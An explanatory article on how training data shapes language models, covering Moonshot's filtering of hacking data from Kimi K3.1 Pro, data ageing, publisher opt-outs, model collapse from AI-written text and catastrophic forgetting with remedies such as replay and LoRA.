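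In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

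The released model therefore fails twice as many tasks as the version without the cuts, but it keeps five sixths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%, and the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it.

The filter may have done so little because it came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the cuts covered mid-training data and reinforcement learning. Whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was presumably still in the weights. Another possible reason is that breaking into software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot's comparison can't separate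 the two explanations.

AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that on three new networks, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. The filter therefore probably did not make the model safe to give to an attacker.

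### Why the rest seems to survive

Filters aimed at one subject mostly did not lower general scores, although toxicity filters did in some experiments. One reason is that single-subject filters have narrower targets and so remove less text. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried removed 39% of their corpus, while even the crude word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed only about 8%, which is too little to have much effect on how well a model learns widely repeated facts.

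The newer experiments also did more to replace the data they removed. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic drew extra pages from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models saw equal numbers of examples. *Deep Ignorance* repeated a small part of the filtered corpus to reach 550 billion tokens. In the last stage of training, it also replaced pages removed by the weaker filter with scientific pages that the classifier had approved. Longpre and colleagues did not replace the pages they removed.

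Part of the difference comes from what researchers count as damage. They record a harmful side effect when a model trained without toxic text becomes worse at recognising abuse, but a success when a model trained without medicine becomes worse at medicine. The remaining tests are mostly broad exams and common-sense questions, which would not reveal the loss of a few hundred specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have unpredictable effects that standard tests miss.

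### Harms that filtering does not prevent

O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to prevent harmful *tendencies*, such as abusiveness or a willingness to attempt whatever a user asks. When they retested Maini and colleagues' models, prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still lead the models to produce more of it.

Some dangerous abilities may also come from text that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical *knowledge*, while the aim is to remove whatever improves medical *ability*, which may not be the same text. Hacking may be an extreme case, since much ordinary code teaches skills that an attacker can use.

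### Who bears the cost

Security defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A filter that makes a model worse at exploiting flaws may also make it worse at confirming that a flaw is real before someone spends time fixing it. Moonshot's published comparison covers only exploitation, so the effect on defenders is unknown.

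A filter meant to remove knowledge of biological weapons could also remove knowledge of infectious disease, toxicology and vaccine research. This would affect doctors and microbiologists, whose questions resemble the dangerous ones far more than an average user's do. Rathi and Radford suggest that companies could offer the filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. Rural clinics and independent researchers may find it harder than large hospitals to prove that they qualify.

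With an open model, a doctor has no one to apply to for access to the removed material. The doctor could paste the relevant pages into the prompt, which probably works when one page can answer the question. It helps much less when the doctor doesn't know which page to look for, as with a rare side effect that the model would have to mention without being asked about it.

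## What happens as the web that models learn from changes?

Even if a developer keeps the same filters and recipe, its training data changes each year because the web changes. New pages crowd out old ones, publishers block the programs that collect training text, and chatbots write a growing share of what is left. In controlled tests, newer crawls and publishers' blocks have barely lowered models' general scores, but they seem to have made models somewhat worse at handling older or more specialised material. AI-written text has harmed models much more in laboratory experiments, but the conditions in those experiments differ from the real web.

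### Training on newer pages

Longpre and colleagues trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They tested the models on five tasks, such as summarising news articles, using dated examples from news, Twitter and science. Before each test they fine-tuned the model on examples of the task, one year at a time, so even the 2013 model could be trained on examples from the same period as the test.

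Fine-tuning on fresh examples did not close the gap. Each year between the pretraining text and the test still lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, from 0.23 on the science task to 0.73 on news summaries. If the trend is linear, a model three years out of date loses about 1.2 points. A one-year mismatch in the fine-tuning examples lowered scores by much more, 2.84 points, so fresh examples are worth having even if they can't fully update an old model.

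Newer models also did worse on older material. The 2022 model scored lower than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years. Scores fell more steeply when the test was newer than the training text. A 2019 corpus contains nothing about COVID vaccines, whereas a 2022 corpus still contains plenty of pages about Obama's first term, although they make up a smaller share of it.

The cause is probably dilution, because each model started from scratch and had no earlier learning for the newer text to overwrite. Suppose that one page in 10,000 of a 2013 crawl discusses a painkiller withdrawn in 2004, compared with one in 40,000 of a 2022 crawl. Even though nobody filtered out the subject, a model trained for the same number of steps on the newer crawl would train on a quarter as many pages about the drug. At the rate Kandpal and colleagues measured, ten percentage points for every tenfold change, its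 accuracy on questions about the drug would be about six percentage points lower.

In models with 20 million parameters, Longpre and colleagues found almost no effect of age (0.08 points a year). They suggest that such small models may lack the capacity to use subtle clues about time. Results from two model sizes are not enough to predict the effect in a model hundreds of times larger.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a longer comparison in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained seven 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, with cutoffs about two years apart, each on equal amounts of text from every month up to its cutoff. On pages from later months, the older models' perplexity was on average about 18% higher than the newest model's. On pages from earlier months, it was only about 0.3% lower. The newest model's small disadvantage on earlier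 pages may understate the effect of diluting older text, because it trained on twice as many tokens as the oldest model.

Mathematics was an exception. On answers from a mathematics forum, the older models' perplexity was 2% to 3% lower than the newest model's, even for answers written after the older models' training data ended. Li, Armandpour and colleagues found that crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for this material. On later versions of the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, the older models' perplexity was about 22% higher than the newest model's. So a newer crawl can improve a model's help with current software and slightly weaken its mathematics. The crawls also change in ways that have little to do with time. In 2017, for example, the share of Wikipedia and news pages dropped sharply.

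### When publishers opt out

Website owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Many of the largest sources of training text began to block AI companies' crawlers in mid-2023, a trend that Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, call a "rapid decline of the AI data commons". By April 2024, honouring these blocks would have removed 5% to 7% of the tokens in C4 and two other large web corpora, according to Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*

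Fan and colleagues measured what a model loses when sites block AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu and removed all pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected when the sites still allowed it. This removed 8% of the tokens, mostly from news, science and health sites. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of the original and filtered datasets.

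The model trained on everything averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the model trained only on permitted pages averaged 42.8%. The permitted-only model leads only because of one test, Winogrande, on which the model trained on everything scored 52.2% and guessing would score about 50%. Without Winogrande, the permitted-only model is 0.3 points behind, and both differences are too small to matter.

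Next, the researchers removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which held about another 4% of the tokens. The average score was 42.6%, and scores did not fall even on questions about political claims and recent changes to Wikipedia articles. One reason is that other websites republish the news. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page, and 0.267% still did after the researchers removed the opted-out sites.

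The opt-outs hurt performance more clearly on other tests. The permitted-only model was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims that people had altered to fool language models. It also got 27.5% of questions about New York Times articles right, compared with 28.9% for the full model, but that is a difference of 14 answers out of 1,000, which could be chance.

Medicine showed the most consistent loss. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. With those pages, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on claims about health and science. The same pages made no clear difference to a model trained on only 90 billion tokens. Perhaps a model has to learn the common facts before specialised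 pages help much, in which case small experiments would understate how much large models lose without such pages. But each figure comes from a single run, and scores varied by about a point between conditions that should have scored the same.

In practice, many developers will lose less data than this experiment removed. When a site blocks Common Crawl, the crawler stops collecting its pages, but earlier copies stay in the archive. A corpus built from the archive might contain a medical site's advice from 2022 but not the corrections it published in 2025. A model trained on that corpus could confidently give the old advice, which may be worse for a pharmacist than using a model trained on none of the site's advice.

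Legal removals could do more damage than opt-outs have so far if they affect text that few other sites copy. Books are probably one example, since Longpre and colleagues' model did much worse without them.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 crawl through an AI-writing detector. It found significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited 10% of the pages. The figure was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

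The 10% is more reliable than the 35%. According to the Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that a program can read, so the 35% comes from at most about 1,500 pages, which are not a random selection. The 35% does match a separate estimate based on the Internet Archive. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake. It flagged any page that scored 0.2 or more, on a scale where 1 means fully AI-generated, so some of the flagged pages are largely human work.

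AI writing is much more common on commercial sites than on university and government sites. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains, 4.6% on .org, and around 1% on .edu and .gov. Universities and government agencies publish a lot of specialised material, and little of it so far seems to be AI-written.

### How a rare fact disappears

Training on text from earlier models can lead to *model collapse*, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety in the original data, with rare facts disappearing first.

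After filtering with the word list, the corpus still has two pages about warfarin and dying skin. Suppose a model learns this corpus perfectly and writes a new one of the same size, mentioning every fact at the original rate. The developer then trains the next model only on the new corpus. On average, the new corpus also has two pages about the side effect, but the number varies by chance. The probability that it has none is *e*⁻², or about 14%.

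Once the number reaches zero, later models have nothing to learn the fact from, so the risk builds up. If *q*ₜ is the probability that all the "descendants" of a single page have died out after *t* rounds, then

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *e*^(*q*ₜ − 1), with *q*₀ = 0

and the probability for two pages is *q*ₜ². This gives 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten. Meanwhile, the 10,000 pages about ibuprofen and bleeding typically vary by only about 1% per round, so that warning is in no danger.

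Real models would probably lose the rare fact sooner, because most would not learn it from two pages. The usual methods of generating text also favour likely words, so common statements become more common with each round (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025, *ForTIFAI*).

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation of language models on the output of the previous one and found that the rare content in the original data disappeared. By the ninth generation the output was nonsense, according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*, but the damage was minor when the researchers kept some of the original data.

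### Does new text replace the old?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't throw away the old web when new pages appear. They analysed linear regression, a very simple kind of model, and compared replacing the data each round with adding to them. If *c* is the error after the first round, then after *n* rounds

error when replacing = *n* × *c*

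error when adding = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *c*

After ten rounds, the error is 10*c* in the first case and 1.55*c* in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65*c*. The second error is smaller because the data accumulates, so the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and has little influence on the result. Small language models behaved similarly in experiments.

In the warfarin example, adding new data instead of replacing the old keeps the two original pages in the corpus, but they can become a smaller share of it. If ten later batches of the same size never mention the side effect, the corpus is eleven times as large and still has only those two pages about it. A developer with a fixed budget can train on only part of that corpus and might miss them. *Collapse or Thrive* tested this situation by accumulating real and synthetic data but training each generation on a sample of fixed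 size. Performance got worse slowly instead of collapsing. This setup is closer to what developers do than replacing old data or training on everything accumulated.

A much smaller amount of outside data can prevent the most extreme failure, in which a model produces gibberish. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports work suggesting that a single outside data point might be enough. But a model that avoids this failure can still lose thousands of rare facts, which one data point could hardly preserve.

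Some theorists are more pessimistic. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite a result that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, even with larger models or more data. "Collapse" in that work means that extra data stop improving the model, which is far milder than the model producing nonsense. Synthetic text passed 1% of the web some time ago, and leading models have kept improving.

### Limiting the damage

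The same study, which Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports has appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a small change to the loss. A model usually gives its own writing unusually high probabilities. The new loss therefore ignores any token that the model already predicts with a probability *p* above a threshold γ:

loss = −log *p* if *p* ≤ γ, and 0 if *p* > γ

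When γ is 0.9, a model that gives "of" a probability of 0.97 after "the risk" learns nothing from that word, while "bleeding", with a probability of 0.02, counts in full. More of the training then goes to words the model predicts poorly, including rare ones.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested this on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the current model regenerated all the earlier text and the researchers added a fresh batch of human writing, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. Models trained with the new loss function tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The test is harsher than the real web in one respect, since the regenerated text replaced the older human writing instead of being added to it. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because in a simple statistical model, 0.85 slowed the loss of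 variety but 0.80 could make variety grow without limit.

Remedies of this kind can make a model's confidence less accurate. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that a related loss, which gives less weight to confident predictions, left a model underconfident. Rescaling the model's probabilities with a single number largely corrected this.

Developers can also choose which documents to train on instead of changing the loss. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gezici and Giannotti (2026) fine-tuned models on the documents that the models predicted least accurately. This reduced collapse and sometimes matched training on human text, without requiring anyone to identify AI-written documents. The method might be riskier on raw web pages, where a document can be hard to predict because it is garbled.

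### Synthetic text on purpose

AI-written text can be useful for training, and developers such as the K2 Team have made trillions of tokens of it. But they control how they make it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), all 486 billion tokens of synthetic text are rephrased from existing web pages, and the training mix also includes original web text. Each rephrased page starts from content that a model did not make up, although rewriting can drop details.

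In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained language models on mixes with different shares of synthetic text and found that performance fell as that share rose.

Average scores may also miss some of the harm. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its mastery of separate skills on school mathematics problems. Skills that were already strong tended to improve while weak ones got worse, so a developer who looked only at the average score could easily approve the new version.

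### Which change is the biggest threat?

AI-written text looks like the least urgent of these problems, although it causes the most dramatic failures in the laboratory. The worst results come from replacing human text with it, which developers can avoid by keeping their old crawls. Leading models have also kept improving while the AI-written share of the web rose to about a tenth, which is good evidence against a general collapse. It is much weaker evidence that models still learn rare facts, because bigger models and better training could raise test scores even if some of those facts were being lost.

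Ageing data has the largest measured effect, mostly on models that nobody updates. Retraining on newer pages fixes this but makes models slightly worse on older material. A developer who notices the decline can raise the share of old pages again.

Opt-outs are probably the greater long-term threat to specialised knowledge, even though they have almost no effect on general scores today. This prediction relies heavily on one set of experiments with small models. Developers can store old pages and collect new ones, but if the main medical publishers block crawlers, new findings may reach the open web only in summaries and news stories. A developer who respects the blocks would then have to buy a licence to get the details.

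## Why does training on new data damage old abilities, and what prevents it?

A model trained further only on legal contracts can lose the ability to answer questions about the drug warfarin, because nothing in the contracts corrects those answers as they get worse. The best-tested protection is replay, which mixes some of the original training text, or text like it, into the new training data. Replay requires extra computation, and it can't add capacity to a small model that has none left.

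### The network that forgot its sums

The problem became widely known through an experiment that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. As French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), they taught a small neural network 17 sums that add one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on 17 sums that add two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the score was 1%, and after 15 rounds it got none right.

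People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but they forget it gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", lost the old pairs little by little as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen traced the network's sudden loss to the feature that makes neural networks useful, a single set of weights that serves every example. Learning one sum can therefore improve or worsen the network's answers to similar ones.

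### Interference in a model with two weights

A model with two weights can show how training on new data damages old abilities. It multiplies each of its two inputs by the matching weight and adds the results. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0). The model gets this right, since 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

The new task is to answer 0 for the input (1, 1), for which the model currently answers 1. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training on this example alone lowers them equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5), the nearest weights that give the correct answer. But the answer for (1, 0) has now fallen from 1 to 0.5. Training on both examples together avoids this loss by finding the weights (1, −1), which get both answers right.

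In a linear model like this one, each training step on a new input changes the answer to an old input by

change in old answer = η × (target − current answer) × (*x*_new · *x*_old)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and *x*_new · *x*_old measures how much the two inputs overlap. If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old answer would not have moved. French argued that overlap between a network's internal representations causes most catastrophic forgetting. Some early remedies therefore let only a few units respond to each example, but the networks then generalised less well.

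Now suppose the model has one weight and one input, and the input is 1 for both tasks. The old task still requires the answer 1, and the new task requires 0. No value of the weight gives both answers, however the model is trained. This model lacks capacity, whereas the two-weight model had enough and its only problem was interference. Better training can prevent interference, but a model without enough capacity will still get at least one task wrong.

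### When a model is nearly full

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies both causes. It cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. By those estimates, a 6-million-parameter model, the size used in several of the paper's experiments, can store at most 3 megabytes.

Researchers pretrained two models of the same size, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. The lightly pretrained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily pretrained one could improve its Spanish only if its English got worse. In further tests, longer pretraining made a model of fixed size forget more. Among models equally good at English to begin with, the larger ones forgot less.

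Developers often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues estimate that 7 to 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a training budget, but developers have trained some small models on as many as 60,000. The largest K2 model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter in pretraining. If the number of tokens per parameter is a fair guide to how full a model is, the small model that a company uses for short questions is more likely to be full than its flagship model.

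Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had already found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and was only about as good as a copy with half its pretraining.

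The copies also differed in their final learning rates, which could have distorted the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained much smaller models without this difference and saw the same pattern. When they added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer.

One explanation uses a simple linear model that learns features one at a time. Suppose the old task needs a feature at strength 1 and the new task needs it at strength 3. In this model, fine-tuning can't create a feature that pretraining hasn't learned, so an unlearned feature stays at 0 and the error on the old task is (1 − 0)² = 1. If pretraining has learned the feature, fine-tuning moves it to 3 and the error is (3 − 1)² = 4, so the model that learned more in pretraining ends up worse at the old task.

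The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B began to decline beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. If the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when the decline begins, the larger model would not reach that point until about 17 trillion tokens.

Fragile weights and a lack of capacity may be related, since a model that has used most of its capacity has few weights that can change without harm. But a lack of capacity can't fully explain why random noise does damage, because noise contains nothing for a model to learn.

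### Words that the new data rarely use

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the weights whose changes cause forgetting. They trained existing models further, mostly on 40 million tokens of Korean, while holding one group of weights fixed at a time. If a model forgot less with a group fixed, changes to that group had caused some of the forgetting.

Much of the damage came from the model's last step. A model has a list of numbers, called an output embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. A token gets a high probability when its output embedding matches the model's internal summary of the text so far. When the model trains on a contract in which "the risk of" is followed by "loss", the probability of "loss" rises and the probabilities of all other tokens, including "bleeding", fall slightly. Medical text would raise the probability of "bleeding" again because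 it is often the correct next word there, but it almost never is in contracts, so training on them keeps lowering it.

These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, magnifies them. It changes each weight by roughly

step = η × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where *m* is the recent average of the pushes on that weight, √*v* is their typical size, and ε is a very small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. When small pushes all point the same way, *m* and √*v* are about equal and the weight moves almost a full step. When pushes alternate in direction, they cancel out in *m*.

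Freezing the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients, which mostly belong to rarely used tokens, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six models, and the models learned Korean just as well. The sixth model, the smallest, broke down at its usual learning rate and showed the same pattern only at a lower one. Han and colleagues then found a simpler remedy, raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. This almost stops changes to the weights that receive tiny gradients and slows the others much less. It removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Editing the embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

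A developer can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by measuring what share of the tokens in the old text are rare in the new text. For one 410-million-parameter model, the share was 34% with new mathematics data, and training on that data raised the model's loss on old text by 0.04. With code, the share was 56% and the loss rose by 0.08. With Korean, the share was 63% and the loss rose by 0.66. The share ranks new datasets by risk for a given model but doesn't predict how much the model will forget.

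The remedy helps much less when the new data use familiar words. With Alpaca, a collection of English instructions, fixing the output embeddings removed at most 12% of the forgetting. Most of the damage was deeper in the model, among weights that the new task also needed. English contracts are probably an intermediate case, since they share everyday words with medical text but rarely use medical terms.

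### Are the two accounts compatible?

Marek and colleagues ask whether a model has room for both old and new knowledge, and Han and colleagues ask which weights cause the forgetting. Their accounts are compatible. If a model can learn Korean equally well with certain embeddings fixed, it never needed to change them, so the forgetting that came from changing them was interference. The remaining forgetting, between a third and three fifths of the total in those seven models, had another cause. A lack of capacity may explain part of it, although interference elsewhere in the model would have the same effect.

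Penalties on changed predictions nearly eliminated forgetting in the experiments by Marek and colleagues, but Han and colleagues found that they also reduced new learning. The results probably differ because the two groups applied the penalties to different text. Marek's group used text in the style of the old data. Han's group assumed no access to old text, so their penalty must have applied to predictions on the new text, which are the ones training is supposed to change. Neither group tried raising ε in a model that was already full, which would help show how much each cause contributes.

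### What post-training costs

Post-training can also cause forgetting. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained GPT-3 on tens of thousands of mostly English prompts to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People greatly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 at two reading tests, a test of common sense, and translation from French to English.

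"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some tasks it could already do, a loss the paper calls an "alignment tax". Mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning made the losses much smaller, and people liked the answers just as much.

Newer models still lose old abilities when trained on new data. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven open models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data. All seven were already finished assistants, so the experiment resembles a company adapting someone else's chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples lowered scores on a suite built from 28 existing tests by an average of 12.7%. Direct preference optimisation lowered them by only 2.4% to 2.7%.

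The table shows how much supervised fine-tuning on legal data changed each family's scores.

| Ability or habit | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the points a good answer needs | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Attempting requests with missing details | −17.5% | −54.9% | little change |
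| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

Qwen also lost some abilities, although it looks safest here. After training on legal data, its 80-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge exam but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests, a loss that a developer who checked only the exam would have missed. Larger models did not consistently keep their old abilities better than smaller ones.

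Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be welcome. A lawyer might prefer shorter answers, and a model that asks for missing details may be more useful than one that guesses. The researchers trained every model with the same settings, and gentler settings might have done less harm. The legal subject matter doesn't seem to be the main cause, because training on the same amount of general instruction data caused similar losses overall.

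### Replay

In the two-weight example, replay means keeping the old example in the training data. For a language model, the developer usually adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replay data

A larger λ protects old abilities more strongly. The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss, but Marek and colleagues got better results by penalising changes in the model's predictions. For each position in the replay text, they compared the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self:

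penalty = Σ *p*_old(*w*) log(*p*_old(*w*) / *p*_new(*w*))

The sum, called the KL divergence, runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. If the old model gave "bleeding" a probability of 0.6 and "clotting" 0.4, and the new model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty is about 0.19. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. The penalty discourages changes to wrong predictions as well as right ones, so it could slow the correction of an outdated fact.

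Companies that adapt open models seldom have the original training text. Marek and colleagues had the model write its own replay text instead. In a modern version of the addition experiment, they taught a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and do a different kind of addition. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill. The model kept all four skills when it wrote examples before each new task and the researchers mixed them into the new training data.

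They also tested a chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Given only the marker that opens a document, it wrote text that resembled its pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report and some Python code. The researchers then fine-tuned it on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With a penalty on changed predictions, the model kept almost all of its score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Pretraining data from another model worked equally well with this penalty. But with the ordinary next-token loss, that data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text.

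This is the only experiment in the study with a billion-parameter model, and most of the others used models with at most 46 million. The tests also provide little evidence about rare facts. If the model mentions warfarin and dying skin in one of every ten million documents it writes, a replay set of 100,000 documents will almost certainly not include it.

Replay data can harm larger models too. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mix of 17% medical questions and 83% general replay data. Across eight public instruction datasets used as replay, the model's average score on four general tests fell from 39.0 to between 35.9 and 38.8. With instructions the model had generated itself, it scored 39.2. Some of that advantage came from GPT-4 and another strong model, which helped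 write and select the answers. When Llama wrote all the answers itself, without any selection, it scored 38.8. Ding and Wang didn't fine-tune a model on the medical questions alone, so their results don't show how much forgetting the replay prevented.

Choosing the amount of replay is another difficulty. Too little leaves old abilities exposed, and too much leaves less of the training budget for new text. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's losses decide. At each step they score a pool of candidate documents, twice as many as they will use, and train on those with the highest scores:

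score of a new document = current loss − loss of a model specialised in the new subject

score of an old document = current loss − loss of the original model

Suppose the original model had a loss of 2.0 on a page about warfarin and the current model has a loss of 2.3. The page scores 0.3, the difference between the two. A contract on which the current model has a loss of 1.9 and the legal specialist has a loss of 1.7 scores 0.2, so the warfarin page comes first. All old documents score zero at the start because the model has not changed yet. The share of replay grows as the model forgets more and has less left to learn, reaching 19% to 32% by the end of training.

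On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way learned as much as one with a fixed 10% of replay, but its loss on general text rose 43% less. The advantage was smaller or disappeared against a larger fixed share. In a test with a 35-billion-parameter model, scores on general tasks fell by 9.1 points without replay, 5.0 with the new method and 4.4 with a fixed 32% of replay. The main benefit is that developers don't have to find a good share by trial and error, but they do have to train the specialist first and then score twice as many documents as the model trains on. A small model can make the selection, as in the 35-billion-parameter test, which used a sequence of documents chosen by a 4-billion-parameter model.

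### Smaller steps and small adapters

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest remedy, since smaller steps disturb old abilities less. Marek and colleagues found that at low rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new task. Below a certain rate, they found, lowering it further hardly reduces forgetting. With replay, their models could train at a high rate without forgetting much, which saved time overall despite the extra text. Springer and colleagues warn that a rate low enough to protect a fragile model can be too low for it to learn the new task well.

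Another option is to freeze the model and train a small addition to it, called an adapter. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A typical weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, which at a "rank" of 16 have about 131,000 weights in total, less than 1% as many. The original weights don't change, so removing the adapter restores the old model. But while the adapter is in use, it changes the model's answers and can still damage old abilities.

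Biderman, Portes and colleagues found that LoRA learns less than ordinary fine-tuning but also forgets less (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024). Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on mathematics and report that LoRA "learns less and forgets more" than ordinary fine-tuning.

That result is weak evidence against LoRA in general. Marek's group used the same very low learning rate for every method, while Han and colleagues found that LoRA worked best at ten times the rate of ordinary fine-tuning. In Han's experiment with Korean, LoRA at its best rate reduced forgetting by 12% but reduced new learning by 27%. Much of the protection came from freezing the output embeddings. When the researchers trained those too, forgetting rose 23-fold.

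The tests in *CapTrack* also fit the older finding, since higher-rank adapters learned more about law and forgot more than lower-rank ones. LoRA therefore usually reduces forgetting only by reducing learning, and a company that wants most of the new skill should expect much of the usual damage.

A developer can also train a separate module for each subject and leave the others alone. In their survey, Chen and colleagues write that this approach could almost eliminate forgetting. However, storage grows with every subject, answers are slightly slower, and less knowledge transfers from one subject to another. The system also has to choose the right module, which is hard when a question involves both law and medicine, such as one about a clinical trial contract.

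### Rewarding answers the model already gives

How much a model forgets also depends on the post-training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, with dozens of settings. When both methods reached the same skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six tests of older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

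Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers and that reinforcement learning favours the ones closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model, asked about ibuprofen and warfarin, answers "It raises the risk of bleeding" 60% of the time, "Avoid the combination" 10% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers. In the idealised case they analyse, the wrong answers disappear and the two correct ones rise to about 86% and 14%, keeping the same ratio. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all read "Avoid the combination" pushes that answer from 10% towards 100%.

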